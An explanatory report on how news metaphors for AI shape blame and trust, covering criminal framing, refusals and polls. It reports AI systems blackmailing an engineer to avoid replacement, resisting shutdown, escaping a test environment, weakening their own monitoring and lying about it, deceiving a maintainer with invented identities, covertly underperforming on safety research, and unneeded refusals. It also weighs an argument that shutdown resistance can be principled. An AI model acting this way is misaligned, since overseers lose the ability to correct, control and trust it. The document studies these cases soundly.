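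### Written principles and good character

News coverage can also make a model seem virtuous by reporting what a company wants it to be. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes a good, wise and honest character. Staff had nicknamed an earlier version the "soul doc", and reporters repeated the name. As metaphors, "constitution" suggests a law that binds the model, and "soul" suggests that the text describes something already inside it.

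Claude's constitution is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than of Claude's character, just as a company's code of conduct is poor evidence that its employees behave well. In it, Anthropic says it expects parts of the text to look mistaken later, perhaps badly so, and warns that training may not produce the character described. This is one reason Anthropic asks Claude to give such high priority to not undermining human oversight. If training has gone wrong, people need to be able to notice and correct it.

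A reader who learns only that Anthropic has given Claude good values could reasonably conclude that Claude needs less supervision, the opposite of what the constitution recommends. Reporters could prevent much of this misunderstanding by writing that a company "is trying to train" a model to be honest, and then describing how the model behaved in tests. We don't know how much difference the wording would make, because the studies of moral advice didn't vary what participants had read about a model's character.

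## When AI is described as a criminal, whom do people blame?

Writers make two main kinds of criminal accusation against AI. When they call it a thief, they usually mean that a company copied the work of artists or authors to train a model. Those artists and authors want payment and a say in how companies use their work. When writers call AI a rogue, a blackmailer or a liar, they mean that the system itself did something wrong and needs tighter control.

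It is not always clear whether people blame the AI or the company behind it. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) quotes press stories in which an artist accuses image generators of "forgery" and "art theft", as if the software committed the crime. But artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued the companies, since they could not collect damages from an image generator. Only about 0.5% of answers in the American metaphor survey compared AI to a thief.

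The word "rogue" makes it less clear whether the company is to blame. When a cashier steals from a bank, the bank is usually one of the victims. A company whose AI "goes rogue" can look like a victim too, even if it built the system and chose what it could access.

### How grammar moves the culprit

A writer can change who appears to be responsible without stating anything false. In each row below, both sentences could describe the same event.

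| The machine does it | People do it |
|---|---|
| The AI stole the artists' paintings. | The company copied the artists' paintings to train its AI. |
| The AI broke into another firm's network. | The testers gave an AI a hacking task and left it connected to the internet. |
| The chatbot lied to a customer. | The airline put a chatbot on its website that gave a customer false information. |

The third row resembles a real case. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger about fares. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

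These pairs differ in more than grammar, because only "stole" implies that somebody committed a crime. A fairer comparison would be "the AI copied" and "the company copied". A third option, "the paintings were copied", names nobody.

Experiments on human accidents suggest that wording can affect blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes one in which a Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin at dinner. Some people read that she "toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more for the damage, and a later study replicated the result. With AI, however, readers also have to decide whether a machine can be at fault, whereas they already know that a person can be.

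### What the headlines left out

In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of safety tests on Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it, along with damaging personal information about the engineer responsible. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could do little except accept its replacement or threaten the engineer. In one version, it made the threat in 84% of runs.

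TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". "Blackmail" is a fair word for what the model wrote, and Anthropic used it too. But someone who read only the headline could easily think real engineers had received threats.

An AI agent has since done something similar outside a test. After a software maintainer rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Anthropic (2026) mentions the case and calls this kind of behaviour "agentic misalignment".

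Real people were also the targets in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

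AISI calls the incident "unsanctioned agent behaviour", and much of its report is about its own decisions. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain their behaviour.

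The headlines mostly blamed the AI. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* referred to "a heap of deception", although the article explains AISI's choices in detail. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* made the model the subject. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, opened by saying that the agent had acted "all without human instruction". Nobody had told the agent to invent identities, but people had told it to solve a hacking challenge. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also focused on the models' actions, though its story reports that the researchers deliberately provided the internet access. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised by the testers, who had given the agents unrestricted network access.

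AI evaluators and developers use moral language too, not only reporters. AISI's report describes "attempts to deceive" real people, and in a separate analysis AISI found that every model it examined tried to "cheat" at least some of the time. In October, in its assessment of the July incident, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

How well such words fit depends partly on what the system had reason to believe. In its first report, AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real internet. AISI later replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This finding makes it harder to dismiss "dishonesty" as a figure of speech.

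A different set of incidents fits the criminal description less well. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude had attacked real systems during tests by an outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Someone who empties a bank vault after being told it is a film set isn't an ordinary robber. The headline "Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies" leaves out both what Claude had been told and the configuration mistake.

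Headlines differed on who was to blame for OpenAI's main incident of the summer, in which its agents got out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* links to two of them. In one, OpenAI's "models went rogue". The other calls the event the "OpenAI attack" and points to a lack of visibility into what AI agents do. The agents were certainly persistent. According to Scientific American, they had used an internal OpenAI system as a message board for weeks, and when the company deleted it, they built another.

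In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported that the agents had "disabled their own monitoring", which makes it sound as if they were planning to escape. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence. Calling the cause "benign" is also a judgement about character, and it favours the company.

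Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped these incidents together although the failures were different. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's testers left a connection open by accident, and AISI opened one on purpose. "Rogue" could describe any of the three, so readers learn very little from the word about what to fix.

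### The tweets about AI art

The experiment by Brewer and colleagues comes closest to testing the "thief" description. In December 2022, they showed each of 1,035 Americans either one of four real tweets about image generators or no tweet. In the first, an AI company founder wrote that "making AI art is real art". In the second, an artist said he was "extremely concerned" because a new generator's pictures looked completely human-made. The third was a CNN headline about artists who were "furious" that their work had been used to train AI. The fourth, from *The New York Times*, gave both sides of a dispute over an art prize.

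Participants then answered questions on scales from 0 to 4. Three measured support for AI art, and two others asked whether image generators "will steal the art styles of human artists" and take their jobs. The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of people who saw no tweet, after adjusting for differences such as age and education.

| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief that generators steal styles and take jobs |
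|---|---|---|
| AI art is real art | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| An artist is concerned | −0.28 | +0.18 |
| Artists are furious | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Both sides | −0.08 | +0.01 |

Only the first two figures for support are statistically significant. They amount to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is larger than the usual effect of changing a metaphor. No tweet clearly changed the belief about stealing and jobs compared with seeing nothing. People who saw the concerned artist's tweet did hold that belief more strongly than people who saw the one about real art, by 0.32 points. (The article's text states this difference the wrong way round, but its table of results is clear.)

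None of the tweets contained the word "thief". CNN's came closest to an accusation of theft by reporting artists' anger that their work had been used to train AI, but it did not change the belief about stealing and jobs. One possible reason is that all participants, including those who saw no tweet, read before answering that image generators rely on existing images from the internet, so they already knew the tweet's main point. The tweets also differed in their pictures and authors, so we can't tell which feature caused the differences in their effects.

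Across all the groups, 47% agreed that image generators will steal artists' styles and 21% disagreed. Many people accept the accusation when they see it in a survey, even though few think of it themselves. The result doesn't show whom they blame, because the question described the generator as the thief, and someone who agreed may have been thinking of the company behind it.

### Does human-like language move blame to the machine?

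Critics of human-like language for AI often argue that it lets companies escape blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. If people talk about the car's poor judgement, they may overlook the developers and operators. For this to happen, the wording must make people blame the machine more and its makers less. Several experiments have measured both.

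Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based the scenario in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* on a portrait that Christie's had described as "not the product of a human mind" and sold for $432,500. Participants read about AI art that either sold for a high price or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Some texts described the AI as a tool and others as an artist.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave people stories about AI systems that had done something immoral, such as giving high-status people priority for vaccines. One version described the system as a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee and has a dog.

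Petersen and Almor had students read about a medical chatbot whose advice had put people in hospital. The two versions differed mainly in grammar. One read, "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other put the company's role first and described the chatbot as only generating a recommendation.

The largest of these experiments used the most realistic texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages of edited articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms.

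| Experiment | People | Blame on the AI after human-like wording | Blame on people and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | About 320 | Higher | Lower for the artist who used the AI, higher for the technologist who built it |
| Joo, free ratings | 163 | Higher (3.0 compared with 2.4 out of 7) | No clear change |
| Joo, shares of 100% | 101 | Higher (10% compared with 6%) | Company's share lower (23% compared with 29%) |
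| Petersen and Almor | 122 | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Hou and colleagues | 718 | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

There is reasonable evidence that human-like descriptions can make people blame a machine more, at least when the description is as heavy-handed as Joo's, but only weak evidence that people then blame its makers less. When Joo's participants rated blame freely, the company received slightly more blame if the AI seemed human (6.0 compared with 5.6), though the difference could be chance. The company's share fell only when participants had to divide 100% of the blame among everyone involved, so any increase for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. Even that result is significant only in a one-sided test, which counts just the predicted direction. The text in that experiment also said that the AI could make intentional decisions, which is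 a reason to blame it and not just a choice of words.

Petersen and Almor report that the students blamed the company less when the chatbot was the grammatical agent, but this effect appears only in a statistical model that includes the students' experience with AI. In the raw data, blame on the company averaged 72 out of 100 when the chatbot was the agent and 69 when it wasn't. They also found that the wording increased blame on the AI among the least experienced students, which is plausible but needs to be tested in a larger study.

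To check whether any text could change views in their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 97 other people articles about severe dangers from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but they didn't change how responsible they thought developers and users were.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling an AI a rogue or a thief changes whom people blame, so the best available evidence comes from these experiments, which used milder language.

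Blame seems to depend more on what the AI does than on how a writer describes it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When a user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose hacking by itself, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50.

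In a third version, closer to the rogue AI of the headlines, the AI wanted power and decided on its own to get money. It received a blame score of 73, no higher than the AI that had picked a bad method for an innocent task. People gave much more blame (94) to a human who chose to hack than to an AI that made the same choice.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants thought the developer had done about as much to cause the harm as the AI had. With the developer in the story, they attributed less of the harm to the user, but their view of the AI was largely unchanged.

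### Where a jury puts the machine's share

In a courtroom, the shares of fault have to add up to 100%, and an AI system can't pay damages for its share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four cases involving generative AI, including a voice-cloning scam and a system that deleted business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI isn't a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it.

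At first, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. One juror put most of the blame for the lost data on the system because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company.

The researchers also asked how much participants thought the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves (agency) or feel pain and pleasure (experience). If people blame AI because they see it as a kind of person, those who perceive more agency should blame it more. The correlation between perceived agency and blame was only 0.12, and the margin of error included zero. The questions were about everyday AI rather than the systems in the cases, which may have weakened the correlation. People may also blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and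 Legal Systems* (2020), respondents largely thought that AI systems and robots were unaware of their actions, whatever responsibility or punishment they assigned to the machines.

The second division shows who could end up paying. Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the juror holds the company responsible for its product and adds the AI's share to the company's, the company ends up with 55%. If the juror instead raises the other three shares in proportion, the victim gets about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. One juror who started with these figures did neither, and assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user.

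In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes jurors who scaled up all the remaining shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 cases (27%), the company's share was smaller, relative to the victim's and user's, than proportional scaling would have made it. In those cases, blaming the AI could still cost an injured person money.

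Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so their study can't show that calling an AI a criminal would make this worse. It does show why the question matters more in court, where a juror has to choose between blaming the machine and blaming its maker, than in a newspaper, whose readers can be angry with both.

### Excusing the makers or playing down the conduct

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the phrase "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. She told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". People in charge sometimes blame the machine. Joo describes how Stanford's hospital left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians off the priority list for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms", and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks".

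Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worries more about the conduct itself. He points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken routes their operators hadn't authorised. The developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent this and still can't. If a report said only that AISI had misconfigured a test, readers would miss what was new about the incident. When people questioned the agent's code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to do that, and "malfunction" describes this poorly.

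We think both are right and disagree less than it seems. Hobbhahn is describing what the systems do, and Mitchell is describing who made it possible. Verbs such as "deceived" and "threatened" describe acts that investigators can check in the records, while nouns such as "liar" and "rogue" also imply a character and motives that nobody has established. A reporter can use the verbs and still name the people: "In a test with open internet access and the safety filters off, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer."

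That sentence is longer than most headlines. But if Hou and colleagues are right that readers respond more to a text's content than to its style, telling them that AISI had switched off the filters will probably change whom they blame more than replacing the word "rogue" would.

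## How do people judge an AI that refuses?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get past the password on her late father's laptop, and it replies that it can't help people get into someone else's device. She has to make sense of the refusal, even though nobody has been harmed and there is no one to blame. She could see the chatbot as a faulty servant, a rebel, a censor, or a conscientious objector, which is a person who openly refuses on moral grounds to do what an authority demands (usually military service) and often accepts a penalty for it.

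| The chatbot is | What just happened | Her trust | The remedy she would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty servant | The product failed | She doubts its competence | A repair, or a rival product |
| A rebel | It put its own will above hers | She doubts its intentions, even when it does good work | Tighter control |
| A conscientious objector | It judged the request wrong and told her so | She may trust its morals more while finding it less useful | To respect the refusal and ask somebody else |
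| A censor | A company decided what she may know | She doubts the company | Published rules, a way to appeal, or fewer restrictions |

The table contains predictions drawn from the metaphors, not findings. Calling the AI a rebel or an objector implies that it chose to refuse, while calling the refusal a fault or censorship implies that the developers are responsible. Both views are partly right about current chatbots, because developers train them to decline certain kinds of request, but nobody at the company wrote the reply about the laptop.

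*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which argues for machines that sometimes decline orders, counts such a refusal as real disobedience towards the user, even if developers built in the ability to refuse. To the company, a chatbot that refuses in this way is doing what it was trained to do. Researchers also use "rebel" approvingly. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes software that weighs moral rules during a task and may depart from its instructions as a result. The paper calls this "moral rebellion", a phrase that would sound like a warning in a headline.

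### A robot that won't block the exit

Refusing can make a machine seem more trustworthy, at least when the refusal is plainly right. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, had volunteers from two US Navy centres read about two warehouse robots. Both robots put a pallet in an empty area when told to. A worker then told each to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One said "Okay" and did it. The other declined, explaining that blocking the exit would break safety regulations.

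The 55 people who passed the attention checks rated both robots. The refusing robot averaged 3.75 for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 5, and the obedient one averaged 2.84. Willingness to rely on the robot, rated from 1 to 7, averaged 4.38 for the refusing robot and 2.86 for the obedient one, a large effect (d = 0.98).

People rated the refusing robot as less predictable than the obedient one, by about three quarters of a point on an 11-point scale. Answers varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance, although Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found a similar one in an earlier study. People trusted the refusing robot more, but they wanted a good way to monitor it just as much as they did for the obedient one.

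The scenario was very favourable to refusal. Readers knew about the exit, the robot cited a regulation instead of its own moral opinion, and the order came from an imaginary worker, so no participant had a request refused. Briggs and Wasylyshyn didn't test mistaken refusals, but suspect that enough of them could make people trust a robot less than one that always obeys. They also cite a 2023 study in which people's trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched their own moral view. A person whose request is refused will often disagree with the decision.

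### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, see answers from two AI models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a language model to sort the rest. The model was 88% accurate on answers held back for testing.

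Pasch separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as being unable to give today's gold price for lack of access to it. He also separated refusals from answers that express a reservation and then help anyway.

| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
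| Helps, with an ethical reservation | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Helps, with a technical reservation | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones when compared with another model's answer. People may resent moral judgement from a machine, and Pasch suggests that such refusals may come across as patronising. The rival answers also differ in how useful they are. When one model admits that it can't look up the gold price and the other states a price, the stated price may be made up, so a sensible user might prefer the refusal. A user who asks for a joke has no such reason to prefer a model that declines to tell one.

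Answers that helped despite a reservation are a better guide to how people react to moral comments than refusals are, because the user still got help. After accounting for model and answer length, Pasch found that an ethical reservation lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points and a technical one by about 10. So people didn't mind a moral caveat any more than a technical one, as long as the answer still helped. Outright refusals lowered the chance of winning by 37 points when the reason was ethical and 21 when it was technical.

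Many of the refusals look unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation software, which flags violent, hateful or illegal content, found nothing to flag in 70% of the requests refused on ethical grounds. Some of these requests were for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time when the software hadn't flagged the request and 11% when it had. When the request concerned something illicit, refusals won 15% of the time and lost 34%.

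These figures measure how satisfied the person who asked was, which is a poor test of whether refusing was right. Someone who wants instructions for a crime will be disappointed by a refusal that others would welcome. Arena users also choose to take part, and some are probably testing what a model will refuse. Pasch acknowledges that the data can't show why anyone preferred an answer.

### The refusal, its wording or its moral tone

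To compare ways of saying no, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate eight exchanges each. The requests sounded neutral, and the researchers supplied a motive. A person asking for classic jokes might have to imagine compiling a coffee-table book, for example, or looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. The chatbot then gave one of five prepared kinds of reply:

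- a flat refusal ("I can't answer that")
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related, safer information
- partial compliance, a vague and general answer that never mentions declining
- a full answer

Full answers got the best ratings, whether the user's motive was innocent or malicious. Flat refusals got the worst, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or offered something else were rated between those two, and giving a reason did slightly better.

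The preference for full answers to malicious requests is less alarming because participants were playing a role. Someone told to imagine wanting offensive jokes can truthfully report that a full answer would serve that purpose. The more troubling finding is that the chatbot's reply strongly affected what people considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive. If this holds in everyday use, people may learn what a chatbot should refuse partly from what it does refuse.

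*As an AI Language Model, I Cannot*, an earlier paper reporting two studies, compared brief refusals with factual, diverting and opinionated ones, and also found that people's reactions depended on the style. Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that a bare refusal is especially frustrating.

Longer refusals did better in the Arena too. One standard deviation of extra length raised an ethical refusal's chance of winning by 9 points, but it raised the chance for answers in general by 8 points, so the benefit may have little to do with softening a refusal. Refusals that stuck closely to the subject of the request gained less, about 1.6 points per standard deviation.

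Chatbot refusals do have a moral tone. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025), whose title quotes HAL's refusal in *2001*, analysed how chatbots refuse "unsafe" requests. They tend to apologise and then raise the moral stakes, telling the user what is "important" and what is "not appropriate". An apology suits a servant, but a lesson in propriety is closer to what people expect from a censor or a priest. Zappavigna didn't study users' reactions, so her work can't show that the lesson is what annoys people.

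The studies suggest that users judge refusals harshly mainly because they don't get the help they asked for. Wording also matters, but less, and the separate effect of moral tone is unknown. Researchers could measure it by comparing refusals that have the same length and offer the same alternatives, and differ only in whether the chatbot calls the request inappropriate or explains that its developers don't allow it to help.

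### Can disobedience be a sign of good judgement?

Safety researchers fear that an AI will refuse to be switched off, which has higher stakes than refusing to tell a joke. Boland (2025) argues in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* that even this refusal can be a sign of ethical reasoning. He discusses two tests that the press had reported with phrases such as "AI revolt".

Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model basic maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down when o3 asked for the next one. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 changed the shutdown script or command so that it could continue. In a version of Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude, which had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness, threatened an executive who planned to shut it down.

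Boland claims that systems which plan and weigh goals will face real dilemmas, where every option may do some harm or an order may conflict with a principle. People don't consider doctors or soldiers safe just because they obey, and the principles drawn from the Nuremberg trials hold a soldier responsible for carrying out a criminal order if a moral choice was possible. Claude wrote in its reasoning that accepting shutdown would respect the company's authority but fail its mission and harm American interests. Boland interprets this as weighing one duty against another.

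He therefore wants testers to examine when and why a system puts a principle above an order, and whether its reasons are good, instead of treating every such case as a failure. He suspects that companies avoid the subject because obedience is easier to measure and because addressing it would require them to say publicly which moral views they accept. He suggests starting where the benefits are clearest, such as deciding which casualties to treat first after a disaster.

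The general point is sound, but the two tests are poor examples of it. Nobody would have suffered if o3 had left a maths problem unsolved. The likelier explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks. Boland accepts this explanation but argues that it misses the ethical dilemma. The testers gave Claude its mission, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its behaviour. Neither system behaved like a conscientious objector, who refuses to fire but still submits to the army's authority by facing a court martial. They behaved more like a soldier who locks his officers in a room, which defies that authority whatever his reasons.

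Safety is also a reason not to let an AI system override its overseers, even when its reasons seem good. Suppose one system has excellent judgement and another has subtly wrong aims but argues just as well. Both resist being shut down and give moral reasons. If overseers can't reliably tell them apart, they can't let the first resist without also letting the second. The possible losses are also unequal. If the good system gives way, people lose whatever it would have achieved in that case, but if the bad one succeeds in resisting, they may lose the chance to correct it. Doctors, by contrast, have licences and track records that others can check, and one doctor's bad judgement doesn't appear in a million copies at once.

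Boland's side rightly answers that overseers can be wicked or wrong. If a system always accepts correction, a bad government could retrain it until it stops refusing. The safety argument relies on laws and other people to restrain the overseers, but the danger remains because these safeguards sometimes fail.

The two sides can still agree on a lot, because a system can refuse to take part in something without preventing anyone from correcting it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes this position and allows Claude to refuse as a "conscientious objector."

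*Blind Refusal*, an April 2026 Philosophy of Computing newsletter by some of the researchers involved, describes a test of 18 models with 1,290 requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The models overwhelmingly refused, though they often suggested complaining through official channels. Grok helped much more often, but it also helped people evade good rules. A conscientious objector has to be able to tell a bad order from a good one, so the comparison poorly fits a model that refuses to help people evade nearly any rule.

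An objector must also refuse openly, so that people know the work hasn't been done and can ask someone else or challenge the decision. By contrast, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on those tasks and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

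Partial compliance, the refusal style that people in the study by Zheng and colleagues liked best, has a little of the same problem, because a vague answer that never mentions declining may leave the user thinking that the chatbot knows nothing more. If developers trained models only to please users, they could reward refusals that users don't notice. That wasn't yet happening in the study. The nine models tested seldom used partial compliance, and the scoring systems that developers use in training often ranked it last. A chatbot could keep most of what people like about partial compliance by giving the general information and saying in one sentence what it left out.

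### Polls on refusing military orders

In early 2026 a refusal by an AI company, rather than by an AI, became national news in the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic still refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By early March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

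People involved in the dispute described the refusal very differently. PBS's *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei using an objector's language. Nolan's *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accused him of lying and of having a "God complex". An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) made a more practical complaint, that the military couldn't work with a model that might unexpectedly block some uses. This resembles a complaint about a faulty servant, and it is the only one of the three statements about refusals by Claude itself.

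The polls asked about the company.

| Poll | Question, shortened | For the refusal | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February, 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict how their technology is used, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | If a company objects to a military use, who should decide? | 42% | 17% |
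| Change Research, same voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |

In the second row, another 23% wanted the company and the military to compromise. The first poll appears in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by ITIF, the technology think tank that commissioned it. The others appear in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). A March poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress similarly found that 53% of voters thought the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give the military unrestricted access.

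Support for the refusal depended heavily on party once the question named the two sides. In the Morning Consult poll, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought companies should be allowed to set restrictions. When Change Research asked voters to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans chose Anthropic. The polls had different samples and wording, but the wider gap is what one would expect if many people answered the second question based on their opinion of the Trump administration. More than half of the adults in the first poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

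During the dispute, Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). Some people may have downloaded it to support the refusal, and others because they had just heard of Claude for the first time.

No published poll appears to cover whether an AI should refuse an unlawful order. The nearest comparison is YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025), a survey of 1,108 Americans about service members who believed an order was illegal. Depending on which president had given the order, 54% to 58% thought the service member should not have followed it, and 22% to 28% thought they should have.

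People may not want the same from a machine. In earlier surveys, a large majority agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. In the Morning Consult poll, 75% considered AI too unreliable for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. A drone that refused to fire would technically meet that requirement, since nobody would die without a human decision, but it would override the human who had decided to fire. Pollsters haven't asked whether people would accept that.

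### An experiment on the metaphors themselves

None of this evidence shows that metaphors cause people's reactions to a refusal. Briggs and Wasylyshyn changed what the robot did, Zheng and colleagues changed how the chatbot replied, and Pasch only observed choices. An angry Arena user may never have thought of the chatbot as a servant or a censor. People may also choose a metaphor afterwards to express annoyance they already feel.

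Researchers could test how metaphors affect people's judgment of a refusal by randomly giving them one of five descriptions of the same chatbot before they use it. Four would present it as a servant, a rebel, a conscientious objector or a censor, and the fifth would use no metaphor. Everyone would make the same requests and receive the same answers, including one refusal. Afterwards, they would rate the chatbot's competence and intentions separately, decide whether to give it another task, and choose between repairing it, restricting it, respecting its decision and making the company publish its rules.

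"Censor" also implies that a company is behind the refusal, and that information could change readers' answers even without the metaphor. The researchers would therefore need additional groups to read the same facts in literal language. As with "demon", the effect could be so small that they would need well over a thousand people per description to detect it.

Researchers should also make the refusal clearly justified for half of the participants and clearly mistaken for the other half. A metaphor may have little effect on how people judge a robot that rightly refuses to block a fire exit, but a much larger effect when a chatbot wrongly refuses to help a daughter open her father's laptop. Detecting a difference between these two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

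## Do these descriptions raise support for regulation?

Most Americans polled in autumn 2026 agreed that somebody should control the companies that build chatbots. People can agree on this even if they disagree about whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

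Other September polls had similar results. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

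Support varies a good deal with the question asked. The table adds figures from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), Fox News (2026), and a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

| Source | Question, shortened | Answers |
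|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Is it important that the US establish guardrails for AI? | 91% yes, 7% no |
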